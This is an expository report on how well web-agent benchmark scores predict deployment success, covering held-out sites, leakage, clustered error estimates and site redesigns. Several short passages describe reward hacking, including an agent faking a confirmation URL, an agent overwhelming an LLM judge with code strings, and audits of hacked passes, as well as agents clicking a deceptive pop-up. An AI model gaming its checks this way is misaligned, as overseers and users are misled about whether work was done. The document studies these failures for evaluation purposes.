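# Estimating how often web agents will succeed in deployment from held-out tests

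## Web agents, their tests, and what deployment success means

A web agent is an AI system that completes a task for a person by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating. Most current agents use a large language model to control an ordinary browser. Developers usually measure an agent by its benchmark success rate, which is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that it completes under stated rules. Someone about to rely on an agent wants to know its deployment success rate, which is the share of real users' requests that it completes correctly under ordinary conditions of use. The two rates can differ widely, and how well the first predicts the second depends a good deal on the design of the test.

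### One booking, step by step

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to book a round trip for one adult on two given dates, with one carry-on bag, for at most $200 in total, with a full refund if the traveler cancels within 24 hours. The agent opens an airline's site and then works in a loop. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop formally, and later benchmarks use much the same scheme. At any moment the website is in some state, which includes things no visitor sees, such as the seat inventory in the airline's database. The agent receives an observation of that state and chooses an action based on the instruction and its history so far. The action moves the site into a new state, which gives the next observation.

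The observation is usually the page's address plus its content, given as raw HTML, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, a compact outline that lists each element with its role and text. The actions are those available to a person, such as clicking, typing, scrolling, going back and switching tabs. To press "Search", the agent gives either a position on the screen or a number that the test software has attached to the button. Long pages soon exceed a model's memory, so many agents keep only the latest observation and their own earlier responses. *TimeWarp* (2026) describes this approximation.

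The agent types the cities, works through the date picker, reads the list of fares, adds the bag fee, looks for the refund rule, fills in the passenger form and pays. Such a loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a maximum number of steps (*RiskWebWorld*, 2026). The same step limit can allow different numbers of actions. In *ComponentBench* (2026), three of the four setups allow one action per step and the fourth allows up to four, so a budget of 20 steps permits 20 actions in the first three and up to 80 in the fourth.

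A run leaves a final state, in which a booking exists or does not, and a trajectory, the record of the pages the agent saw and the actions it took. A judge (a person, a program or another language model) decides from these whether the run succeeded. The agent's closing message that the flight is booked does not establish success. For an order, Zhou and colleagues propose checking whether it has been placed. Benchmarks usually check final answers, page addresses, database fields or page states, according to *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), and most published results then reduce each trajectory to a single success value.

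### Four places to run the test

The cheapest test environment is a set of cached pages, which are saved copies of real sites. Tests on them are repeatable, but Xue, Qi and colleagues point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) that the agent can only follow the path an annotator recorded, because pages off that path weren't saved.

A simulated website is a working copy of a real site, or an invented one, that runs on the tester's own machines, so a script can reset it and a program can inspect it. WebArena has 812 tasks and includes a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Such mock sites leave out anti-bot defenses, real payment and gradual changes in content, all of which *WebPageBench* (2026) lists as missing from its own suite.

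Live websites are public sites as they stand on the day of the test. They bring back the variety of the web, but *WebAnything* (2026) points out that they make it hard to fix the starting state, repeat a run and keep the agent from taking actions with real consequences. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles the last problem on 144 live platforms by blocking only the final request, such as the one that would place an order.

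The fourth environment is real users' requests. *BrowserArena* (2025) collected tasks from users and had them vote on which of two agents did better. But these users were recruited from a survey platform to think up tasks, so the mix of tasks may not match what customers usually ask for.

### The deployment success rate as a sum

Sort the requests that users make into kinds, for example flight bookings, price comparisons and form submissions. Then

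D = Σ w × a × p

where D is the deployment success rate and the sum runs over the kinds. For each kind, w is its share of all requests, a is the chance that the site admits the agent, and p is the chance of a correct result once admitted. Admission here has to mean that the site serves every page the task needs. An airline that lets the agent search and then stops it at checkout has not admitted it for a booking. The formula needs no assumption that admission and skill are independent, because p refers only to requests on which the site let the agent through.

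The sum matters because an agent's success rate varies by type of task. In ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models from the spring of 2026, passed 50% of the finance tasks, 23% of the travel tasks and 11% of the developer tasks. A bank and a travel company would have seen quite different rates from the same agent. Benchmarks also weight task types, but the weights rarely come from users. Zhou and colleagues chose WebArena's categories after reviewing about 200 examples from their own browser histories. A plain average over tasks then sets w by how many tasks of each kind the annotators happened to write.

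The site controls much of a, which is why a is kept apart from p. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) fetched the same pages repeatedly, changing only the user-agent string, the text a browser or bot uses to identify itself. Of 4,705 popular sites, 21% refused requests labelled ChatGPT-User and 0.5% refused requests labelled Firefox. These refusal rates are an upper bound for a large vendor. Anthropic's own fetcher, which sends requests from an address the company has published, received 77% of the pages that an imitation of it had been refused. The study also did not cover login and cart pages, where a booking is most likely to stall.

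Travel looks worse than average. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried the home pages of 555 merchants with two clients that openly declared themselves automated. Neither client could read the page on 19% of all the sites, or on 43% of the 35 travel sites. That is a small sample, but if bookings were spread evenly over those travel sites, *a* could not exceed 57% for such a client. The benchmark reports separately on agents that work inside the user's own browser with the user present. Many agents look like ordinary browsers, since their user-agent strings are often generic and not all of them identify themselves (*FP-Agent*, 2026). Sites can still block them, because there are other ways to detect automation. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found soft blocks on 7–15% of 10,000 sites across four configurations of automated browser. So *a* depends on both the agent and the site, and the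 same model can have a very different *a* in two products.

Published success rates differ in whether they already include a. On a simulated website, a equals 1 by construction. Xue and colleagues removed sites with strong bot protection from their live benchmark, so their success rate is close to p, but only for the sites that remain. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lets a person step in when a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) appears on a site the task depends on, which also isolates p. ClawBench counts most outside blockers as failures, so its score is nearer to a × p, and multiplying it by a again would count the same refusals twice.

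### What the definition leaves open

Deciding whether a result is correct requires several judgments, including how to interpret the task's wording. Akkil and colleagues audited WebVoyager, an older set of 643 tasks on live sites, and found one with an instruction to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, though its writers apparently only wanted the agent to find one. An agent that finds a suitable hotel without booking it passes or fails depending on how the grader reads the instruction.

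Partial completion is harder to score. In ClawBench, six of the eight models had many of their failures at the last confirmation page, which the agent reached but did not confirm. Under pass-or-fail scoring, these failures count the same as never loading the site. A correctly completed form with only the "Pay" button left to press is worth quite a lot to a traveler sitting at the screen, but nothing to one who delegated the job and went to bed.

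Scoring can also miss side effects. A judge that checks only for the right booking will pass a run that made the booking twice. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) showed agents on simulated sites a pop-up promising free bitcoin, and the three models they tested clicked it in 87% to 98% of 112 tasks. Those models are now old, so the rates should not be read as current. But a check on the booking's final state still misses anything else the agent agreed to along the way.

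Stopping to ask the user is the hardest case to classify, since it can be too cautious or the right thing to do. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) observes that benchmarks mostly test agents without supervision, whereas a product may require the user's confirmation before a consequential action, and that scores may therefore understate how useful an agent is. Sometimes even a skilled agent can't find the information it needs. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort whose rate page includes a mandatory charge in the nightly price but does not mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget cannot know whether the stay fits it. Of 330 online stores they assessed, only 18 let an agent work out the full total, although they could not gather enough evidence to rank most of the 330.

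A workable convention is to decide in advance which questions the agent may ask, count a run as a success only if the end state is right and nothing else has changed, and report the shares of partial runs and justified stops separately. Without such a convention, two teams can score the same trajectories and report different values of p.

### How a high score can fail to travel

Suppose a developer tunes the booking agent on one simulated airline site, either by reinforcement learning or by writing rules and keeping those that raise the score. In WebArena's formal model, the same action in the same state always produces the same next state. Tuning rewards whatever works in the simulation. The agent can therefore choose its actions as well from features that never vary there, such as a button's position, the URL pattern or the absence of pop-ups, as from the meaning of the page, and tuning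 does not penalize it for relying on those features.

*AI Agents That Matter* gives the example of STeP, an agent that led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024 with a success rate of 35.8%, more than double the best baseline in the original WebArena paper. Several of the forum tasks require visiting a user's profile, which STeP did with a hard-coded rule that added "/user/" and the user's name to the current address. The rule works only on sites that arrange their addresses this way. Such risks also compound. If a task depends on 30 such rules, and each independently has a 98% chance of still working, the chance that all of them work is only about 55%.

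Three separate faults can keep a test score from carrying over to deployment. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) helps to distinguish them by listing conditions under which a test score estimates performance on new cases: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them.

An overfitted agent is no longer independent of its test. It has learned the particular pages, in the extreme case as a lookup table from task to answer, and it does worse on new pages of the same kind. Testing on held-out material, which is kept out of training and tuning, can detect this.

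Distribution shift means that the test cases come from a different population than the cases in the field. Even an agent that learned its tasks well and without shortcuts may fail on real sites, which change their layouts, load slowly and return errors, if the simulation did none of this. When Kara and colleagues injected network errors into WebArena, the success rate of an agent built on GPT-4o fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, often because it gave up where a person would have reloaded the page. Held-out tasks from the original simulation would not have revealed this weakness.

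Reward hacking is a fault in the scoring, so it can appear on any page. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes it as exploiting shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements while violating its intended objective. If the checker for a booking only looks for an address ending in "/confirmed", an agent can pass by typing that address without booking anything. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that during training, an agent learned to fill its actions with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model acting as judge and led it to approve failed runs. Fresh test pages don't prevent this if the same checker scores them, so someone has to read the trajectories or use a different judge.

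A false pass can come from a hack or from a checker too weak to notice incomplete work. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, found both when they audited passing runs on coding and tool-use benchmarks. They counted a pass as a hack only when there was evidence of a mechanism, intent and an effect on the grade. On one coding benchmark, they found hacking on 73% of the tasks that Claude Fable 5 had passed, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The test setups were not identical, so the drop is only descriptive, but it is large enough to suggest that hacking varies between models and that an old audit is weak evidence about a new agent.

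### Predicting the level and predicting the rank

A test can be used for level prediction, which means forecasting an agent's success rate in deployment, or for rank prediction, which means forecasting only which of several agents will do better there.

A test can rank two web agents correctly and still overestimate how often each will succeed in deployment. For example, booking agent A might complete 80% of tasks on a simulated airline site but only 45% with real customers, while agent B completes 60% on the simulated site and 35% with real customers. A company could use this test to choose the better agent. But if it also used the test to decide how many staff it needs to handle agent A's failed bookings, it would plan for 200 failures in every 1,000 requests and get 550.

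The ranking of two agents tends to hold when the difference between test and field hurts both equally. If sites turn both away at the same rate, both results are multiplied by the same a, and A stays ahead. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves a more general version, in which every task has a difficulty from 0 to 1. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between two models changes with difficulty. W is the average distance the benchmark's tasks would have to move along the scale to match the field's mix (the Wasserstein distance). The gap on the benchmark and the gap in the field then differ by at most L × W. If L is 50 points over the whole scale and the field is 0.2 harder on average, with W also equal to 0.2, the gap can change by at most 10 points. A would therefore keep its lead of 20 points but could lose a lead of 3.

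The theorem's assumption that only difficulty differs is a strong one for the web. If agent A identifies itself as an agent and airlines block it, while agent B works inside the customer's own browser, B can succeed more often despite its lower p.

Evidence from neighboring fields mostly suggests that rankings carry over to new tests better than absolute scores do, with exceptions. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that changing the mix of test data in language-understanding datasets affected rankings less than absolute performance. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) discuss a competition for industrial agents in which teams saw their scores on a public test and the organizers then ran a hidden one. For planning tasks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 over 20 teams, but hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower, so the public test predicted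 rankings fairly well and absolute scores poorly. For execution tasks, which are closer to what a web agent does, the correlation was −0.13. With only 13 teams, that figure is compatible with anything from a strong reversal to moderate agreement, so it neither shows that rankings fail to carry over nor supports the claim that they do.

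## Testing on websites and domains the agent was not trained on

The most direct way to measure overfitting to particular websites is to withhold whole sites from training and test the agent on them. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of this test for web agents that later work, including *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026), still uses.

### The three splits of Mind2Web

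Deng and colleagues chose 137 websites popular in the United States, in 31 domains under five headings: travel, shopping, service, entertainment and information. Crowd workers thought up 2,350 tasks for these sites and carried them out in a browser that recorded every action and saved every page. The researchers trained on 1,009 of the tasks and divided the rest into three test sets:

- New tasks on known sites: 252 tasks from 69 sites, drawn at random after the researchers had set the other two test sets aside.
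- New sites in known domains: 177 tasks on sites absent from training, under headings that the training data cover.
- New domains: all 912 tasks under information and service, two headings that the training data leave out entirely.

The second set has only ten websites in all, according to *Synapse* (2023), although Deng and colleagues' wording could mean ten from each heading.

Mind2Web scores individual steps, where a step is one click, one typed entry or one choice from a list. Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable page element. Operation F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's operation, including any text it types, and the recorded operation. A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation are right. The step success rate is the share of steps that succeed, averaged over tasks. A task succeeds only if all its steps succeed.

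The best agent used a small model to shortlist 50 elements on each page and a larger one, Flan-T5-XL, to choose among them. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned both on the training tasks. They also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the larger model, giving them three worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them.

| | New tasks, known sites | New sites, known domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
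| Flan-T5-XL, step success | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL, whole tasks | 5.2% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4, step success (50 tasks per set) | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5, step success | 17.4% | 16.2% | 18.6% |

The fine-tuned agent's step success fell by 13 points on new sites and by no more than that on new domains. Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty comes mainly from how each site is designed and responds, and much less from its subject.

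Part of the loss could come from the new sites being harder. The two models without fine-tuning give a rough estimate of this effect: GPT-3.5 lost about 1 point on the new sites and GPT-4 about 6, so unfamiliarity would account for roughly 7 to 12 points. This estimate is imperfect because both models chose from a shortlist made by the fine-tuned small model, and GPT-4 ran on only 50 tasks per set. The known-site score is also probably too high. *AdaptAgent* (2024) found that many of the test tasks closely resemble training tasks, and rebuilt the split to test on the tasks least like any other on the same site.

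The whole-task rates provide almost no information about the gap because they correspond to only 13 successes out of 252, 9 out of 177 and 26 out of 912.

### Why a matched step is not a completed task

Suppose the booking agent picks the wrong date at step 2. Mind2Web marks that step as failed and then, for step 3, shows the agent the page that the crowd worker reached after choosing the right date. This inflates the step score, because the agent never has to notice its mistake or recover from it. But the score can also be too low, because the saved pages cover only the recorded path. An agent that applies the right two filters in the opposite order fails both steps. Since one error raises the score and the other lowers it, both by unknown amounts, no fixed correction turns a step success rate into a task success rate.

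Even with a fair step score, the chance of completing a task falls quickly as the task gets longer. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 invented websites and 369 tasks, and divided each task into basic interactions such as setting a filter or dragging a slider. Across ten agents, the success rate on a task with n interactions was about 0.62ⁿ, which is 62% for one interaction, 38% for two and 24% for three.

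Pham-Dinh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 3,100 recordings of single interactions from 52 of the sites and tested it on the 13 withheld sites. Its success on single interactions rose from 55.3% to 80.3%, but its success on whole tasks barely changed, from 38.7% to 39.2%. Whole-task success fell on three outside benchmarks, for example from 45.5% to 32.8% on WebVoyager, because the model had learned to stop after one interaction. A team that tested only single interactions on the withheld sites would have seen a gain of 25 points and released a worse agent. When the researchers added a planner that gave the model one interaction at a time, whole-task success on the withheld sites reached 58.1%, compared with 45.2% for the same planner with the original model.

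### Recent studies that train on some sites and test on others

Many studies that train web agents still test them on new tasks from the training sites. Several studies from 2026 test agents on whole tasks on unseen sites, but they differ in how they separate the training sites from the test sites.

In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) pooled ten existing task collections. They set aside 1,167 test tasks, each on a different website, and deleted every training task on those websites. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on live sites.

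In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent rebuild real sites as working copies. They trained two small models on 97 of these copies, using only runs that a program had checked, and excluded sites that overlap with their test benchmarks. One of those benchmarks was WebArena-Lite, a shortened version of WebArena with the same five sites.

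In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) selected 10,000 of the 52,000 recorded steps in AgentTrek, a collection of agent runs generated from online tutorials. They chose steps that were relevant to the goal and unlike one another. They describe the training data by number of steps, not sites, so we cannot relate their gain to the number of sites.

*WebHarbor* (2026) describes 153 rebuilt sites. Its team used 123 for training and withheld 30, including all 15 that appear in WebVoyager. The WebVoyager result therefore tests the agent on sites it had not seen during this training, either as copies or as originals. Whether skill learned on a copy transfers to the original site is a separate question.

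| Study | Training material | Unseen test sites | Whole-task success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 292,092 tasks on 127,645 sites | 1,167 live sites | 26.2% → 42.9% |
| Chae and colleagues | 97 rebuilt sites | 5 (WebArena-Lite) | Qwen3-4B: 7.9% → 13.9%; Llama-3.2-3B: 3.0% → 12.7% |
| Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues | 10,000 steps from AgentTrek | 5 (WebArena-Lite) | Qwen2.5-7B: 5.5% → 14.5%; Gemma3-4B: 6.7% → 11.5%; Qwen3-8B: 16.4% → 21.2% |
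| *WebHarbor* | 2,288 tasks on 123 rebuilt sites | 15 (WebVoyager); 5 (WebArena) | 60.2% → 81.2%; 26.1% → 28.8% |

Training on some sites can clearly help agents on others. The low absolute success rates come from small open models, so they don't measure how well the best current agents perform.

The WebHarbor agent's gain depended heavily on the test, at 21 points on WebVoyager and under 3 on WebArena. WebVoyager tasks mostly involve finding information, which may be easier to learn than placing orders. The agent may also have partly learned what GPT-4.1 accepts, since GPT-4.1 supplied the reward during training and judged the WebVoyager runs, whereas programs check the results on WebArena. The WebVoyager starting score of 60.2% also comes from another team's earlier report, and the live sites may have changed since.

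Tests on unseen sites can also show that training made an agent worse. When Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all 52,000 AgentTrek steps, its success rate rose slightly on WebArena-Lite but fell from 35.2% to 33.3% on WorkArena's simpler business-software tasks. For a version trained on the same steps with shortened pages, the WorkArena rate fell to 15.5%. Testing on more AgentTrek tasks might well not have shown these drops.

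Bai and colleagues also trained with half of the subdomains removed. The best success rate was then 31.0%, compared with 34.5% when training used all of them, according to the raw results published with *WebGym*. This seems slightly at odds with Mind2Web, where new domains were no harder than new sites. Both findings can be true, because a wider range of domains also brings a wider range of page designs. The 3.5-point difference is also less than twice its standard error if we treat the two results as independent.

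### How a withheld site can still leak

Leakage means that information about the test reaches the agent before or during the test. Deleting the test sites from the fine-tuning data prevents only one kind of leakage.

Pooled training datasets can also overlap with the test sites. Chae and colleagues compared their method with training on the Agent Data Protocol, which merges many earlier web-agent datasets. Training on the pooled data raised Llama-3.2-3B's score by 6 points on WebArena-Lite and by nearly 13 on Online-Mind2Web, the live benchmark of Xue and colleagues. They attribute the larger gain to overlap, because the pool includes Mind2Web and related data. That explanation is plausible but unproven, and Qwen3-4B got slightly worse on both tests after training on the same pool. The results for Chae and colleagues' own method need similar caution, because they chose their candidate sites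 from the lists in Mind2Web and Online-Mind2Web. They call only the WebArena test fully out-of-domain.

Testing an agent on a different benchmark doesn't guarantee that the websites will be different. Bai and colleagues chose not to hold out any whole benchmark because so many of them share websites and task types. One of their ten sources, PAE-WebVoyager, has 128,499 synthetic tasks on just 13 sites. An agent trained on that source and tested on WebVoyager would be working on familiar sites, even though the benchmark would appear new.

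Separating training and test tasks by site can also fail, because a task may involve more than one site. One WebGym task starts on a preprint server and requires the agent to find how many undergraduates attend the university that runs it, so the agent also has to visit the university's site. If that site is reserved for testing but a task like this stays in the training set, the agent may still practice on the site. A careful tester would check every address the agent visited in the training trajectories, as well as the site named in each task.

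The test set can also leak through repeated use, which *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists beside more familiar routes, such as test items that share a source with training items. A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score has tuned on the test set without training on it. Bai and colleagues compared their training settings on the 1,167 test tasks and reported the highest score, so 42.9% is probably a little high as a forecast for other new sites. But the standard error is only about 1.4 points, so picking the best of a dozen or so settings could hardly produce a gain of almost 17 points.

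Leakage through pretraining is the hardest to prevent. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 20 benchmarks and four public base models, some of the models wrote out complete test questions and answers although the prompt contained neither. An agent on the live web can also find material from the benchmark during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between finding the benchmark's name, its questions, and its questions with the answers.

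An agent that has memorized the answer to a test task will score higher on the test but do no better in deployment. Familiarity with a site, however, can help in both. A model that learned the layout of a large airline's site in pretraining will still know it when a customer wants a flight. This familiarity inflates a deployment estimate only when the test sites are more familiar to the model than the sites customers use. A test on 15 famous websites is therefore too optimistic for an agent that will mostly serve people booking at small hotels. Invented sites, such as those of Pham-Dinh and colleagues, avoid this problem if their makers keep them private, but they may not closely resemble real ones.

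### How many independent tasks a test contains

Tasks on the same website tend to succeed or fail together. If the agent can't operate an airline's date picker, it will fail nearly every booking task on that site, and ten such failures provide little more information than one. A test with many tasks on few sites therefore contains less information about new sites than its task count suggests.

The standard correction comes from survey statistics. Let n be the number of tasks, m the number of tasks on each site, and ρ the within-site correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines this correlation, for any grouped data, as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. When ρ is 0, knowing a task's site doesn't help predict its outcome, and when ρ is 1, all tasks on a site have the same outcome.

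The average result on one site has variance (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where σ² is the variance of a single task's result. The second factor appears because each task's result varies together with the m − 1 others on its site. Averaging over all the sites gives (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). A test with independent tasks would have the same variance if its number of tasks were

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

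If ρ is 0.1, for example, WebVoyager's 643 tasks on 15 sites, or about 43 per site, give a divisor of 1 + 41.9 × 0.1 = 5.19 and an effective number of tasks of about 124. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 sites, or about 2.2 per site, so its divisor is only 1.12. Its effective number of tasks is about 268, so it provides more information about new sites than WebVoyager does, despite having fewer than half as many tasks.

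| Test | Tasks | Sites | Effective tasks, ρ = 0.03 | Effective tasks, ρ = 0.1 | 95% margin at ρ = 0.1, for a success rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 643 | 15 | 285 | 124 | ±8.8 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136 | 290 | 268 | ±6.0 points |
| Mind2Web, new sites | 177 | 10 | 118 | 66 | ±12.0 points |
| Mind2Web, new domains | 912 | 73 | 678 | 424 | ±4.8 points |
| WebGym test set | 1,167 | 1,167 | 1,167 | 1,167 | ±2.9 points |

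Writing more tasks for the same sites soon adds little precision. As the number of tasks per site, m, grows, the effective number of tasks approaches the number of sites divided by ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 a 15-site test can never be more precise than a test with 150 independent tasks. Bai and colleagues use one task per site, so their effective number of tasks equals the actual number.

The true ρ for web agents is uncertain, but *WebHarbor* reports one agent's results on each of WebArena's five sites, which allow a rough estimate. When the test software logged the agent in automatically, its success rates ranged from 21.9% to 33.3%. Chance alone could produce that spread, so the estimate of ρ is near 0. When the agent had to log in itself, the rates ranged from 3.9% on the forum to 34.6% on the shop, and a standard variance calculation gives a ρ of about 0.03. Five sites are too few to determine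 ρ, but 0.1 may be too high. Even at 0.03, WebVoyager's 643 tasks provide slightly less information than Online-Mind2Web's 300.

The formula assumes that every site has the same number of tasks, and using the effective number in ordinary error formulas is only a first approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns. The effective number is most useful for planning a test. Once the results are in, a tester can compute clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for grouped questions because they adjust to the correlation in the data. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, below which these errors come out too small, so a 15-site test will look more precise than it is even after this correction.

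The correction applies when you treat the test sites as a sample of the sites the agent will encounter later. A company whose agent will only ever work on the 15 sites in the test doesn't need it, because those sites are the whole population and the only uncertainty is about other tasks on them.

### What a test on unseen sites predicts

A test on withheld sites estimates how often the agent will succeed on a new site, provided the test sites resemble the new ones. Mind2Web's test sites are popular, mostly in English and mostly American, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. WebGym covers far more of the web's small sites but counts each test site once, regardless of how many people use it. To estimate the success rate for a particular group of customers, either result needs reweighting to match the sites they use. The estimate also applies only to requests on sites that allow the agent in.

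Most deployed agents will work on a mixture of familiar and new sites. If f is the share of requests on sites the agent trained on, its average success once admitted is

p = f × p(known) + (1 − f) × p(new)

Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks on known sites and 45% on new ones. If 80% of its customers' requests concern known sites, the average is 57%, and the new-site score alone would be 12 points too low. If only 10% do, the average is 46.5%, and the known-site score alone would be more than 13 points too high. The forecast therefore needs both scores and an estimate of f. Mind2Web's splits provide both scores, although only for single steps. Bai and colleagues' headline result gives only p(new), which suits their aim of measuring generalization, but a company whose customers use familiar sites also needs the known-site score.

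The ranking of agents depends heavily on the kind of unseen site they are tested on. *WebHarbor* includes results for OpenWebRL-4B, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on live sites, and for the checkpoint it was trained from. The trained agent scored 14 points higher than the checkpoint on WebVoyager and 6 points lower on WebArena. Its training tasks came from WebGym, whose sources include PAE-WebVoyager, so WebVoyager's sites may not have been new to it. A buyer who wants an agent to look things up on large public sites still has reason to choose the trained version. The WebArena result is a better guide for a buyer who wants an agent to operate a shop's back office. The trained agent completed 21.1% of WebArena's store-administration tasks and the starting checkpoint completed 24.6%, a difference of only two tasks out of 57.

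## Testing across time

A website the agent trained on can become unfamiliar when its owner redesigns it. A temporal split checks for this by training the agent on earlier material and testing it on later material. The later material may include a new interface, new content or new tasks, and each can expose a different fault.

Suppose an airline moves its date picker into a pop-up window but sells the same flights as before. An agent that now fails had learned the old layout rather than how to choose a date. If the airline instead keeps the page and changes its fares, routes and baggage rules, a failure suggests that the agent answered from memory or that the test's answer key is out of date. A tester can also hold out tasks by using only those written after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. An agent that does well on older tasks and badly on these may have been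 trained on the older ones. On the live web, interfaces, content and tasks usually change together, so a tester can't tell from a drop in the score alone which change caused it.

### Old and new versions of the same site

*TimeWarp* isolates the effect of the interface by changing the page design while keeping the goals and underlying data the same. It has 231 goals and three sites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop), each built in six versions that imitate different periods of web design. The versions differ in where the search box is, whether a long article has a table of contents, and whether an advertisement pops up over the shop. Versions 1 and 2 imitate the early web, and version 5 imitates current design. Version 6 is mostly a plain, minimal design, so it is not simply the next step after version 5.

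To produce training data, GPT-5 carried out tasks by following plans that people had corrected. The team trained smaller models to imitate its successful runs, including its written reasoning, then tested each model three times on each of the 103 goals left out of training. The table gives the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, which read each page as an accessibility tree.

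| Training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

The agent trained on version 1 scored 13.3 points lower on version 5 than on version 1. The untrained model dropped only 3.2 points, so about 10 points of the agent's loss come from training on the old design. That training had raised the score on version 1 by only 1 point. A developer who tested only on version 1 would have released an agent that succeeds about half as often on the current design as the untrained model.

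The steady decline from one version to the next is less consistent across models than the overall loss. Llama-3.1 8B, trained the same way on version 1, scored 18.1% on that version and 17.8% on version 4, then fell to 7.1% on version 5. With only 103 goals, differences of a few points between neighboring versions are weak evidence of a real change.

Training on five versions gave nearly equal scores on every version, including 29.7% on version 6, which this agent had never seen. But it also used about five times as many recorded runs, and scores under this training method rose roughly linearly with the number of runs. The variety of designs therefore better explains why the scores were even than how high they were. When the team trained an agent on version 6 and then on version 1, the agent got worse at version 6, so training on versions one after another may not work as well.

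How the agent perceives the page also matters. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a model that accepts both text and images, had a gap of 7.4 points between the site versions where it did best and worst when it read HTML, and 8.1 points when it read the accessibility tree. The gap was 18.8 points when it saw screenshots with a numbered label on each element. The team concludes that visual agents are more vulnerable to change, probably because a site's appearance changes more than its code. However, the input made little difference for Gemma-3 12B, which had a gap of 7.4 points with labelled screenshots and 6.5 to 7.2 with text. Qwen's visual scores were also lowest on the oldest designs, at 2.6% on version 1 against 21.4% on version 4, so they are weak evidence that it would fail when a modern site is updated.

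The sizes of these effects don't transfer directly to a deployed agent. The versions span decades of web design, whereas a deployed agent faces months of change. The team re-created the old pages using coding agents and incomplete archives, and acknowledges that they may differ from the originals. The test covers three sites, which leaves out social media, government portals and many other kinds of site. All the tested agents are small open models. The best completed 37.7% of tasks after training on all six versions, compared with 97.1% for people. A stronger model may adapt to a redesign that causes these models to fail.

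*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested MindAct, the fine-tuned agent from the 2023 Mind2Web study, on 40 tasks, using both the saved pages and the live sites of 2024. On the saved pages, MindAct got 44.3% of steps right, ahead of GPT-4 at 28.4% and GPT-3.5 at 15.5%. The live tests were scored on milestones that any route to the goal must pass, and there MindAct came last at 25.5%, behind GPT-3.5 at 35.4% and GPT-4 at 41.1%. The passage of a year may have caused part of this reversal, but the move to live pages and the change of metric could have caused it too. In whole tasks, the difference was 3 successes against 4.

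### How fast test tasks expire

Tasks in a live benchmark go out of date as the sites change. When a shop closes or a site removes a filter, a task that was once easy can become impossible for any agent.

Pan and colleagues found this when they turned Mind2Web's recorded tasks into a live benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, and maintained it for three months. Xue and colleagues later checked their own sample of Mind2Web tasks before building Online-Mind2Web. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to decide which WebVoyager tasks they could still use to evaluate the agents they had trained in *RMSWeb*.

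| Check | Tasks | Affected | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, after about a year | 780 from Mind2Web | 96 (12%) | Task no longer applicable |
| Pan and colleagues, three months of upkeep | 542 in Mind2Web-Live | 7 (1.3%), and 11 more (2.0%) | Task expired; recorded path changed |
| Xue and colleagues, after about two years | 650 from Mind2Web | 47% | Task invalid or reference path outdated |
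| Liu and colleagues | 643 from WebVoyager | 55 (8.6%) | Task outdated and new dates could not repair it |

The 12% and 47% figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that expiry quadrupled in the second year. Before sampling, Pan and colleagues excluded tasks that mention specific dates or times, so 12% is too low for Mind2Web as a whole. Xue and colleagues' 47% includes tasks that an agent can still complete by a route other than the recorded one. Those tasks are no longer valid in a test that compares each click with the recording, but they are still valid in one that checks only the outcome.

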